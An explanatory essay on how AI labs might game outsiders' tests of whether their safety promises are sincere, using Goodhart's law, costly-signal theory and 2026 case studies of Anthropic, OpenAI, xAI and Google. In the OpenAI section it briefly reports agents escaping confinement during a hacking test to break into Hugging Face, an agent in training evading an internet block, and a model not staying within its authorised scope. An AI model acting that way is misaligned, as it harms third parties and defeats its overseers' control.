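# How AI labs can game known tests of their sincerity, and how evaluators can keep the tests informative

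## What a sincerity test is, and why publishing it can weaken it

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make safety promises that outsiders have few ways to check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a policy on what they will do if a model becomes able to help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Most of these promises began as voluntary, and the decisions that keep or break them happen inside the company. Outsiders such as journalists, researchers and campaigners therefore rely on *sincerity tests*, which are observable signs that they take as evidence that a lab means what it says.

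Evaluators commonly use three such tests. First, they ask whether a lab has given something up for its stated beliefs. This is informative at first because a lab without those beliefs would rather keep the money. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. Second, they ask whether the lab tells regulators, investors, customers and recruits the same thing, since a lab that says whatever each listener wants to hear will sooner or later contradict itself. Third, they ask whether the lab announced in advance what would make it stop, slow down or change course, because it then commits itself before anyone knows how inconvenient keeping the commitment will be.

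These tests all work best on a lab that is not thinking about them. A lab that knows what evaluators look for can stage a sacrifice, tidy up its messaging, or announce a condition that will never be met. *Gaming* a test means producing the sign of sincerity without being sincere. From outside, a lab that does this can look identical to a sincere lab that passes.

### Safety frameworks and the people who check them

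Many of the promises at issue appear in *safety frameworks*, which are labs' published policies linking dangerous capabilities in their models to safeguards or limits on release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so. All twelve frameworks covered deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and later updates to the policy. Nine covered conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

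Several kinds of people hold labs to these texts. Commitment trackers record promises and whether labs keep them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs one for the Seoul pledge. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reported the group's finding that most companies that made the pledge had not met every component. Index makers score several companies on one list of indicators. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, does this in its AI Safety Index. Academics do similar work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored companies' public behaviour against eight promises from 2023 and gave the best performer, OpenAI, 83%. Journalists draw on all of this and add their own reporting.

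In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentator on the Seoul pledge complained that people paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. In practice, the test was only whether a lab had a safety plan, and a lab can pass that test by writing one.

Six US companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four voluntary commitments: internal controls on models, a team to oversee those controls, an outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the reports. Someone tracking these commitments can easily confirm that a team or committee exists, but will find it harder to learn whether it ever delays anything.

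### What it means for a company to be sincere

A company has no single set of beliefs. A large lab will employ some researchers who joined because AI frightens them, some salespeople who think the fear is overblown, and executives who disagree with one another and change their views from year to year. There is therefore no good answer to what the lab really believes, and even a founder's private conviction would not settle what the company does.

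The *sincerity* of a lab, as defined here, is the degree to which its stated reasons and promises predict what it does when acting on them means giving up something it wants. This definition leaves out inner states. Sincerity can differ by subject. For example, a lab's statements about cybersecurity may be a good guide to its conduct even if its statements about regulation are a poor one. An evaluator learns very little when a lab keeps a promise without having to give anything up. Almost any lab that promised to test its models would do so if no deadline were at risk.

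The definition also separates the company from the people in it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, later described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to them could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Anthropic dropped the core commitment to pause in February 2026, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it could not keep such a commitment alone while competitors pressed ahead. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher attributes the episode to market pressure, not negligence. She notes that two critics, Dominik Hermle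 and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that cut into returns.

Even if Karnofsky's account is entirely true, the promise to pause was a poor predictor of what Anthropic would do. Counting that against a lab that changes its mind for good reasons is only partly fair, because the definition covers stated reasons as well as promises, and Anthropic can argue that its underlying aim of reducing the danger from AI never required it to fall behind alone. But an outsider who relied on the promise was wrong about what would happen, and sincerity in this sense is about whether outsiders can rely on what they hear. A lab that wants room to change course can say beforehand what would lead it to do so.

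### How much a pass should move an evaluator

Labs rarely have to make real sacrifices to keep their commitments, so evaluators have to estimate sincerity before such a moment comes. A test helps only to the extent that sincere labs pass it more often than insincere ones. The measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the pass rate among sincere labs divided by the pass rate among insincere ones. If the ratio is 1, a pass gives no information about whether a lab is sincere.

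Suppose, for simplicity, that every lab is either sincere or insincere, and that an evaluator thinks a particular lab is 50% likely to be sincere. Suppose also that 80% of sincere labs and 20% of insincere labs pass a certain test. Out of 100 sincere and 100 insincere labs, 80 sincere and 20 insincere ones would pass, so 80% of the passes would come from sincere labs. A pass should therefore raise the evaluator's estimate from 50% to 80%.

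Then the test becomes well known. Sincere labs pass a little more often, say 90% of the time, because they learn to document what they were already doing. Insincere labs learn to produce the sign, and 70% of them now pass. Of the same 200 labs, 90 sincere and 70 insincere ones pass, so the estimated chance that a passing lab is sincere is 90 out of 160, or 56%.

| | Before labs know the test | After labs know the test |
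|---|---|---|
| Sincere labs that pass | 80% | 90% |
| Insincere labs that pass | 20% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 4 | about 1.3 |
| Estimate after a pass | 80% | 56% |
| Estimate after a failure | 20% | 25% |

An evaluator who keeps using the old rates will report 80% confidence when the correct figure is 56%, and nothing in the lab's behaviour will reveal the mistake. At the weaker ratio, a lab would have to pass six tests to bring confidence back above 80%, and that assumes the tests are independent. They hardly are if a lab that is good at gaming one is also good at gaming the next.

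Publishing a test weakens a failure as evidence much less than it weakens a pass. In the example, a failure still lowers the estimate to 25%, nearly as far as before, because a lab that fails a famous and easy test either did not bother to produce even the sign of sincerity or could not. Evaluators who report only which labs passed leave out this evidence.

Real pass rates are hard to calculate because doing so would require an independent record of which labs were sincere. But a test that every lab passes is easy to spot. If all twelve frameworks in METR's count contain something on accountability, the presence of such a section cannot distinguish between them. A commitment to halt development, which eight of them contained, could at least separate those eight from the other four.

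### Goodhart's law and its variants

This loss of information is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which is that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people act to score well on it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, formulated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, which he reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line. He was struck that the relationships broke down worst for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets.

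The best-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (Hoskin, 1996) had said nearly the same thing a year earlier. Strathern's later article, *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000), is, if anything, closer to the problem with labs. It remarks that audits of academics claim to test performance, while everyone knows that they test how amenable academics are to auditing. Similarly, a lab with a good policy team can be very amenable to evaluation whether or not it is sincere.

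*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law, and each has a counterpart among AI labs.

In the *regressional* variant, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so picking the top scorer also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems about agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose a tracker ranks labs by how much safety material they publish. The top lab is probably both more sincere than average and equipped with a large communications staff. This can happen even if no lab is gaming the ranking. The tracker can correct for it fairly well with Bayesian reasoning, by adjusting the top scores towards the average.

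The *extremal* variant arises when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the far end. Among everyday promises, stricter wording may well go with firmer intent. That link can break down when a lab promises to stop work even if every rival continues, because the lab could lose its place in the market by keeping its word. Gallagher calls Anthropic's policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made, and an evaluator who rewarded the strictest text would have rewarded a promise that did not last. Strictness may not be the only reason, however. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. With Anthropic, that makes four of the eight companies whose frameworks had covered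 halting development.

In the *causal* variant, the person measuring intervenes in a way that breaks the link between sign and quality. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Publishing one used to be voluntary, so it gave some hint about the lab. For companies covered by the law, it now shows mainly that they obey the law. The law may still do good because it gives the promises legal force, but a tracker should stop giving labs credit just for having a framework.

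In the *adversarial* variant, another party has its own goals and knows what the measure is. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it to Campbell's law, the psychologist Donald Campbell's claim that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it. A possible example is xAI, which published a framework in August 2025 saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher's text calls the 49% an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is a rate of lying.) A single score just under the limit is weak evidence of gaming, because the later model may simply lie less. A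 series of models scoring just under it, while other measures of honesty stayed flat, would be much stronger evidence.

The adversarial variant matters most for sincerity tests because the labs read them. Unlike noise, a lab can study a corrected test and adjust again. It can also cause the other three failures on purpose, for instance by putting effort into whatever part of a score is noise. A sincere lab gains a little from learning the test, but an insincere one may have its whole reputation to gain, which lowers the likelihood ratio. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use, and that the regressional variant hardly seems to be what the law was about. The complaint about breadth has some force, since an evaluator can know that a lab is adapting without knowing how, but the evaluator can still expect a fix to stop working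 eventually.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing a measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large gaps occur. Applied loosely to labs, the weak form resembles a likelihood ratio of 1. The strong form resembles a ratio below 1, where insincere labs pass more often than sincere ones because they try harder, so a pass should lower the evaluator's confidence that a lab is sincere. That could happen if a few labs managed to appear vastly more sincere than their conduct justifies.

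### Gaming, lying and real improvement

People can game a measure without making a false statement. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) describes hospitals with a target for emergency department waiting times. Staff keep patients in ambulances outside, before the clock starts, so the recorded figure is accurate even though patients wait just as long. Altering the figure would be falsification, which Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate with a teacher who changes grades.

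Suppose trackers begin to ask whether outside testers get six weeks with each model before release. A lab that gives them one week and reports six is lying. A lab that gives them six weeks with an early version that lacks the capability that matters, and truthfully reports six weeks, is gaming the test. Another lab has always given testers six weeks with the final model and starts publishing the dates because trackers want them. This honest compliance is why the pass rate of sincere labs rises in the example above. A fourth lab had no outside testers until the trackers asked, then brought them in, and gives them the full six weeks even when that delays a launch. The test has made that lab better, which is what most trackers hope for.

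These cases call for different responses. Checking the facts exposes a lie but not gaming, because a lab can game a test without saying anything false. An evaluator can detect gaming by checking what the lab does just outside what the test measures, which version the testers had, or what happens when compliance puts the lab at a disadvantage. Labs that comply honestly or have improved will pass these checks. A lab's motive for improving does not matter here. If it began external testing only to raise its score on an index, but now continues even when this puts it at a disadvantage, its statements have become a better guide to its conduct.

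Real disputes are rarely this easy to classify. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cyber capability. Gallagher reports that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), and that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two outside commentators, found no ambiguity in the text. Because OpenAI disclosed the problem, this is not a simple case of lying. It could be gaming, or it could be good-faith compliance with a badly drafted rule. Knowing whether OpenAI read the rule that way before it benefited from doing so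 would help distinguish the two.

Gallagher also describes a dispute over Google that depends on which model its Deep Think mode was running on, a fact outsiders could not check. When Google upgraded Deep Think that same month, a spokesperson said that it ran on an existing model, Gemini 3 Pro, and that the earlier safety evaluations therefore applied. Google later added that it had carried out further evaluations. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. If she is right, the spokesperson's statement was false, whether by mistake or deliberately; otherwise, Google may simply have followed its policy.

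Claims of improvement need the same scrutiny. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey of companies is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half of the companies (five of nine) completed the latest round, after little interest at first. But Tegmark has an obvious stake in the survey having an impact, and filling in a questionnaire takes a lab very little effort. Better evidence would be a lab that changed a practice because of the index and kept the change even when it delayed a release.

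## Working out what a sacrifice cost the lab

How much outsiders can learn from a lab's sacrifice depends on how much the lab ended up losing, which is often far less than the headline figure. A lab can forgo $200 million in sales and still come out ahead once the delayed sales arrive and good publicity brings in new customers. An insincere lab would make the same choice. This kind of act is a *staged gesture*, which the lab presents as a sacrifice even though its net cost is small, absent or never paid.

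### Spence's condition

The economic theory of costly signals goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is. Spence showed that education can reveal productivity even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it takes more effort for less productive people.

In his example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker will not get *y\** of education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which means *y\** is above 1. The more productive worker will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which means *y\** is below 2. Education therefore separates the two groups when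 *y\** is between 1 and 2. If *y\** is below 1, both groups get that much education, and if it is above 2, neither does.

Evaluators therefore can't conclude anything from the size of the cost until they compare it with the reward for being believed. If employers paid 3 to people with diplomas, a requirement of 1.5 would no longer screen out the less productive workers, because they would find it worth meeting too.

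The other requirement is that the signal must be a better deal for those who have the quality. In Spence's example, they find studying easier. Two labs that delay the same product may lose the same amount of money, but a lab that really thinks its model is dangerous also gains time to make the model safer. An insincere lab gets only the publicity. A gesture is informative when it loses a lab too much money to be worthwhile for publicity alone, but not so much that a sincere lab would refuse to make it.

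### Five steps from the headline figure to the net cost

An evaluator can estimate the net cost as follows.

1. Find the gross cost, meaning the revenue, contracts or time that the lab gave up compared with what it would otherwise have had. Use what the lab could foresee when it decided. A loss that surprised everyone says little about what the lab was willing to pay.
2. Subtract whatever the lab merely deferred. Customers who wait two months for a model and then buy it have cost the lab two months of sales at most.
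3. Subtract the gains in publicity, hiring, investor interest and political goodwill, again as far as the lab could foresee them.
4. Ask whether the law, a security problem or a lack of capacity would have forced the act anyway. If so, the lab gave up nothing by choice.
5. Check that the lab actually paid. A promised sacrifice earns its publicity on the day of the announcement, while the bill may come years later or not at all.

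Suppose a lab delays a model by two months for safety testing. The lab loses $200m in sales during the delay, but recovers $160m of that later from customers who waited. The delay also earns it goodwill worth $60m. The net cost is $200m − $160m − $60m = −$20m, which is a gain of $20m, so an insincere lab would have delayed the model too.

If the lab lengthens the delay, it forgoes another $100m in sales each month. A smaller share of the sales comes back, because customers get impatient and move to rivals. Goodwill still grows, but slowly, because most of the favourable coverage came with the announcement.

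| | Two months | Three months | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forgone | $200m | $300m | $400m |
| Sales that come back later | $160m | $210m | $240m |
| Value of goodwill | $60m | $70m | $80m |
| Net cost | −$20m (a gain) | $20m | $80m |

A lab that cares only about money would accept a delay of up to a little more than two and a half months, but would rather release the model than accept a longer one. If a sincere lab values the extra safety at $50m, it will accept the three-month delay but not the four-month one. An evaluator who gave credit only for a four-month delay would therefore pass neither lab.

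Real estimates are much rougher than this, and goodwill is the hardest part to value. If the goodwill from a three-month delay can only be estimated at between $40m and $100m, the lab could have lost as much as $50m or gained as much as $10m overall. The evaluator should then report that it is unclear whether the delay cost the lab anything.

Evaluators can also lower the net cost of a sacrifice by rewarding it, so the more they reward it, the more it has to cost the lab up front to be evidence of sincerity. If a respected index raises the lab's grade because of the three-month delay, and the better grade wins $50m of business, a net cost of $20m becomes a gain of $30m.

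### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The two later disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Pentagon demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their tools, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Anthropic objected to Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop those objections. The Pentagon cancelled the contract and then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

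The most detailed figures for the gross cost are in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, which reports what Anthropic's executives told a court in March. The head of public sector business expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone, and that the total effect across the business could be "multiple billions". The chief commercial officer said that one partner had switched to a rival model, which removed an expected pipeline of more than $100 million, and that a financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract.

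These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. They are also forecasts from a company that was asking a court for relief, which gave it a strong reason to make the damage look severe. The deals that had already gone wrong are stronger evidence than the forecasts, and they suggest that customers outside defence were reacting too.

Much of this damage came from the blacklisting, not from the lost contract. Whether the blacklisting counts as part of the sacrifice depends on whether Anthropic foresaw it. Anthropic had fair warning, since Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the refusal that the administration was threatening to pull the contract and take "other drastic steps" by that Friday. Anthropic could hardly have known how severe those steps would be, so a reasonable estimate of the expected cost is the contract plus a substantial chance of much larger losses.

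Little of the lost business seems merely delayed. OpenAI took over the Pentagon deal within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Some of the business could return if Anthropic wins in court, but the litigation is unresolved. In August, a California judge found that the government's action was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case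 Next?*).

Claude quickly became the most downloaded app in the United States. Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up each day in the following week (Fortune, 2026). At an assumed price of $20 a month, replacing $150 million a year would take roughly 625,000 paying subscribers. If a million people signed up each day for seven days, about 9% of them would have to pay for a full year, which is ambitious but conceivable. Replacing $2 billion would take over eight million subscribers, more than the seven million sign-ups assumed here. The surge might therefore have covered the lost Pentagon contracts, but probably not the losses that Rao described as possible.

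Anthropic's later growth does not show how much the dispute cost it either. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* gives the company's revenue as $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, fourteen times the figure a year earlier. A company growing this fast can lose a billion dollars of business without a visible dip in revenue, and nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. The $150 million was, however, less than 1% of its annualized first-quarter revenue of about $19 billion.

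The government was pressing Anthropic to accept its terms, so nothing forced the company to refuse. But even an insincere lab could have had business reasons to do so. Amodei has argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and a company might well want to keep its product away from a use where a failure could kill people and ruin the company's reputation. A lab that has built its brand on safety might also lose the customers and staff who came for the safety if it gave in. The fair comparison is between what Anthropic lost by refusing and what it would have lost by accepting, which may have been considerable.

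The refusal was also narrow. Amodei said that Anthropic already supported about 98 to 99 percent of potential uses, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he offered to keep serving the Pentagon with the two restrictions in place. Anthropic may have been keeping its sacrifice as small as possible, or it may have wanted the contract and given it up over the two points it would not concede. Either way, the refusal is evidence of how Anthropic acts on surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, but a poor guide to how it would act on other issues, such as slowing down its research.

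The appeals court judges wrote that they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The judges held that the case depended on what Anthropic did, not why, so they had no need to examine its motives. Evaluators therefore should not count the remark as a finding of sincerity.

When Anthropic refused, it probably stood to lose more than it would gain. The company could foresee losing the contract and being punished, but it would have needed unusual confidence to predict a million sign-ups a day. The refusal is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a gesture whose rewards were obvious in advance, though it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic's losses and gains were both on record.

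### Mythos Preview and the value of holding a model back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and called it too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The company offered the model only to invited organisations for defensive security work, under the name Project Glasswing. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but one that "could pay off in the long run".

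The gross cost was whatever the public would have paid for Mythos while it was unavailable, and outsiders can only guess at that amount. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on June 9, so customers who wanted such a model in April had to wait only about two months, and many probably did. The release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed for its share offering (Fortune, 2026). Holding Mythos back in April also made it easier to present the June release as a success. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* presents the launch as a demonstration to investors that Anthropic could sell frontier AI at scale without catastrophic misuse.

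The publicity was also much easier to foresee than in the Pentagon case. In 2019, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse, and the decision made the model famous. Anyone planning the Mythos announcement would have known that calling a model too dangerous to release attracts press coverage.

An evaluator should also ask whether Anthropic had enough computing power in April to serve an expensive new model to everyone. If it did not, it could only have offered a restricted release, and it gave up nothing by restricting access for safety reasons. An early public release might also have exposed the company to lawsuits if criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks, so even a lab that cared about safety only because of its own legal bills would have had a reason to delay.

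The danger may still have been real. A sincere lab facing the same danger would have done much the same, so the restriction does little to distinguish sincere labs from insincere ones. It resembles the two-month delay in the example, where the lab recovers most of the sales and gains substantial goodwill.

Anthropic's conduct after June may be more informative. Fable 5 came with safeguards that blocked fewer than 5% of sessions and a rule that Anthropic would keep all traffic for 30 days to monitor it. Unlike a single delay, safeguards that annoy customers are a continuing cost to the lab. By September, Anthropic had updated its models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the new versions stop as many attacks with fewer false alarms, the change is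 better engineering. If they stop fewer attacks, the lab has reduced its sacrifice after getting credit for it. Outsiders could tell which happened by testing both versions.

A lab deserves no credit for a suspension it was ordered to make. On June 12, the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, as itbb recounts in the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The article points out that an ordered shutdown and a voluntary pause look much the same from outside, because the models become unavailable either way. It proposes three marks of a real pause: the lab holds back its next model instead of withdrawing its last one, the pause starts before release, and it follows a rule that the lab accepted in advance.

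### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures of its own controls. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their confinement during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20, an agent in training got around a block on internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI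 had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The gross cost includes idle staff and equipment, delayed research, and lost sales of GPT-6.1. OpenAI could limit the cost of idle equipment by moving its computing power to other work, such as serving customers, so an evaluator should ask what the machines did during the pause. Much of the research and sales may only have been postponed. The August pause had ended by the time OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and an outsider cannot tell whether it delayed that release. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks. At that pace, skipping GPT-6.1 may cost little more than a month of sales. By the time Anthropic published its share-offering document in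 late October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to a 6.2 version in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

It is harder to tell here than with the Pentagon refusal whether OpenAI would have had to stop anyway. A company whose software has just broken into another company has to find out how it happened, whatever it believes about the dangers of AI. Its lawyers would insist on it, and its insurers and large customers might too. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a defective product that a bank, for example, would not want working on its accounts, so shelving GPT-6.1 could have been an ordinary decision about quality.

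The same caution applies to the limits on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI at first gave only trusted testers access to the model's strongest cyber capabilities, and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos. Each company lost some sales, most of them probably only deferred, and gained a good deal of favourable attention while it was preparing to sell shares.

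OpenAI's strongest claim to a real sacrifice is the September pause, because it had no end date. A lab can estimate what it will lose in a two-week pause, but not in one that lasts until new safeguards are in place, provided it doesn't lower its standard when the pause becomes inconvenient. Evaluators could learn a lot from when training resumed, which safeguards were in place by then, and whether anyone outside OpenAI agreed that they were sufficient. If the pause continued after the immediate leak had been fixed, while rivals kept releasing models, it would be hard to explain as damage control.

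OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos are about equal when judged by the same five steps. Both were sensible responses to a real danger, and a lab that cared mainly about its reputation could have chosen either one.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

An older case shows why the fifth step, checking that the lab made the sacrifice, is so important. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise attracted wide coverage and presumably helped OpenAI recruit researchers, who need computing power for their experiments.

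In May 2024, team leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Those sources were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI's best defence is the wording of its promise. The four years run until July 2027, so it could in principle have given the team little at first and more later, and safety work by other teams might count towards the total. Whatever OpenAI intended, the promise was flawed because nothing in the announcement let outsiders measure progress along the way.

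The phrase "secured to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded, because it fixed the amount at 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company later had ten times as much, the same amount would be 2% of the total, and it was to be spread over four years. Anyone tracking such a promise should immediately record what the percentage refers to, when each part falls due, and who will be able to confirm it.

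By the time the team dissolved, OpenAI had received the publicity and, if the reports are right, had given up only a small part of what it promised. An evaluator who gave OpenAI full credit in 2023 would have been giving it for the announcement alone.

### The charge of "pre-IPO marketing"

Some critics think the labs' talk of danger and restraint is a way of making money. In June 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic had announced preliminary filings for share offerings, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus told Daily Sabah that the companies' talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". He thought it was meant to calm a public backlash against AI. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument.

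When Anthropic has answered, it has said that the public needs to discuss the risks while the technology advances. It said this about a July advertisement that put the question "Can AI be trusted?" over pictures of burning homes and gravestones. According to NDTV Profit (2026), the advertisement drew widespread criticism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had taken it for satire. Altman is a competitor, so his mockery is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. The public reaction suggests that warnings about AI don't reliably work as marketing, but a company can run a bad advertisement for entirely commercial reasons.

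Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, gives a more useful reply. The State of AI, a news site, reports his view that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors are advancing. Coxon had no obvious reason to flatter a company he had just left over his fears about AI. But he was describing the safety work, and a company can employ sincere researchers and still use their warnings to sell its products.

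The charge is strongest against statements that require no sacrifice, such as talk of a slowdown that would happen only if every rival joined in. A lab can say such things before a share offering and carry on as before. The charge fits the Pentagon refusal much less well. Rao told the court that the blacklisting could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money, which a campaign aimed at investors would normally try to avoid. He had an interest in saying so, and investors do not seem to have been put off for long. Nolan gave Anthropic's value as about $380 billion in April, and by October prospective investors were reportedly discussing a valuation of $1.8 trillion or more. But in February, nobody could have counted on that increase.

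Mowshowitz, however, reads Anthropic's share-offering document as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If it made sacrifices mainly to impress investors, that document would be the natural place to advertise them. A cynic could answer that the sacrifices were meant to impress customers and regulators, and that Anthropic was always going to tell investors something different.

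Marcus's charge would be easier to judge if he and others said what it predicts. If the restraint is marketing, the labs should give up the least when they publicise it most, and the restraint should fade once the shares are sold. Evaluators can record each lab's restrictions and safety spending now and compare them with what remains a year after the offering.

### Why penalties are harder to stage

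In every case so far, the lab gives something up now and outsiders try to infer what it will do later. International relations scholars call this a sunk cost and contrast it with *tying hands*, where an actor loses something only if it breaks its commitment. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the distinction to governments that want to reassure rivals about powerful AI. They argue that when the stakes are very high, it will be hard to tell restrained actors from aggressive ones using signals that only convey information. An aggressive actor can find it worthwhile to look restrained for years if the eventual prize is big enough.

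A penalty tied to an outcome, unlike a gesture, costs an insincere lab more than a sincere one. Suppose that a lab agrees to pay $500m if it ever releases a model without the outside testing it has promised, that the agreement earns it goodwill worth $60m, and that outsiders can prove 80% of violations. A sincere lab puts its chance of breaking the promise at 2%, and an insincere lab puts its own at 40%. The sincere lab's expected penalty is 0.02 × 0.8 × $500m, or $8m, so it would gain $52m by signing. The insincere lab's is 0.4 × 0.8 × $500m, or $160m, so it would lose $100m. The insincere lab will therefore either refuse to sign, which is informative, or sign and keep the promise, which is what the evaluator wanted.

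Bauer (2026) analyses the same mechanism in *Three Ceilings*, a working paper on markets for expert services such as law and consulting. AI can now write a persuasive legal memorandum for almost nothing, so the memorandum no longer shows that a competent lawyer wrote it. A promise to pay if the advice is wrong still signals competence, because an incompetent adviser expects to pay more often.

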